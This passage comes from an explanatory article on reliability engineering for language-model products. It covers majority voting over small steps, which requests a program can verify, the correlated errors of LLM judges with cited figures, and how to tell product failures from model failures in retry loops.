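where $c$ is the price of one call, $s$ the number of steps and $v$ the share of answers that the software keeps. The required lead $k$ grows only with the logarithm of $s$, so a task twice as long costs little more than twice as much. Larger steps would be ruinous. With 10,000 moves per call, the model would rarely get them all right, and their formulas put the cost at more than 10,000 times as high. They calculated that gpt-4.1-mini would be thousands of dollars cheaper for the full run than the other commercial models they considered, including reasoning models that made fewer mistakes.

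The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Its steps are known in advance, each has one right answer under the given strategy, and the current position contains nearly everything needed for the next move. Software can also check instantly whether two answers match. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company whose lab led the work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would execute the same plan at almost no cost, but they wanted to test the method.

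They also tried a version in which the model split up the task itself. It multiplied five-digit numbers without a mistake and six-digit numbers with about 95% success. This is promising, but these problems still have one exact answer. The contract company could use voting to check whether clause 8 sets a penalty for late payment. Voting on the three main risks would be harder, because five good answers might name different risks or describe the same ones in different words.

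### Which requests a program can check

How much any of this helps depends on whether the software can recognise a good answer.

| Request | What can check it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a schema | A parser | Wrong information in the right fields |
| Stay under 50 words | A word count | A short answer that leaves out the main point |
| Write code that compiles | The compiler | Code that does the wrong thing |
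| Write code that works | Tests | Mistakes in cases the tests don't cover |
| Quote the clause behind each risk | A text search in the contract | A real clause that the model misunderstood |
| Keep a polite tone | A person or another model | Whatever that judge misses |
| Choose the most relevant risks | A person or another model | The same |
| State only what is true | A reliable source, if there is one | Claims the source doesn't cover |

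Some checkers never accept a wrong answer, but they are rare outside formal work. One is the proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. It may run out of time on a correct proof, but then the proof only has to be tried again.

The row about quotes shows how a developer can make part of a vague request checkable. No program can check whether a risk is real, but if the developer requires an exact quotation for each risk, a simple text search will catch every invented quotation. The model could still quote a genuine clause and get its meaning backwards.

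### A second model as judge

Many companies have a second model, the judge, check the first model's output for tone, relevance and truth. This is much cheaper than hiring lawyers, but the judge makes mistakes too. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight judge models on the MATH-500 problems. On average, they accepted 93.1% of the correct answers, but also 50.7% of the wrong ones. If the contract company's judge had the same error rates and the first model was right 90% of the time, the share of wrong answers would fall from 10% to 5.7% among the answers it accepted, still far above the 0.55% in the earlier example.

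Asking more judges has limited benefit because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter, so a company has to test on its own task whether extra judges are worth paying for.

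Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. That may not sound like much, but a standard formula for $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$ gives

$\dfrac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \dfrac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$

Ten judges therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only two to two and a half independent votes on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and that using more than five judges added almost nothing.

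The judge also shares errors with the model it is checking. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. They therefore overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrate stronger ones. Using a different kind of system may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which score work against written criteria, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

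Judging factual claims is safer when the judge has evidence to check them against. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of judges that have no source text and can all miss the same corrupted fact. Its method sends the riskier approvals to a check against evidence. The contract company already has the evidence, so it can show the judge the clause and ask whether the first model's claim matches it. The judge can still misread the clause, so the company should have a lawyer check a sample of the answers it accepts.

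### What a repair outside the model proves

A retry loop can make a product dependable without changing the model's weights, but the model still makes mistakes, so the loop's success doesn't show that the product was at fault before. In Verma's test, Haiku 4.5 put every first answer in a code block whether or not a later one passed, and gpt-4.1-mini kept making wrong moves that the voting removed. Similarly, stored bits in computer memory occasionally flip, and error correction repairs them before anyone notices, but that doesn't mean a lack of error correction caused the flips.

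A successful retry doesn't make the failure product-level, because a retry with an error message is a new request, and a silent retry doesn't correct the first answer. Haiku's code blocks count as a product-level failure because constrained decoding could have prevented them, not because a retry removed them. A company that leaves out an easy check is still partly responsible when broken JSON reaches a customer, even if the model caused the error.

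Sometimes the developer's rules cause the failure. In Verma's test, gpt-4o-mini failed to complete only one run, which ended on a requirement that the prompt never mentioned and that the model could learn about only from the error messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 times on the same schema, and in 18 of those cases a text exceeded the length limit by at most about a quarter. All 18 passed when Verma rechecked the stored answers with higher limits. They count as model failures only if something in the program needed the original limits.
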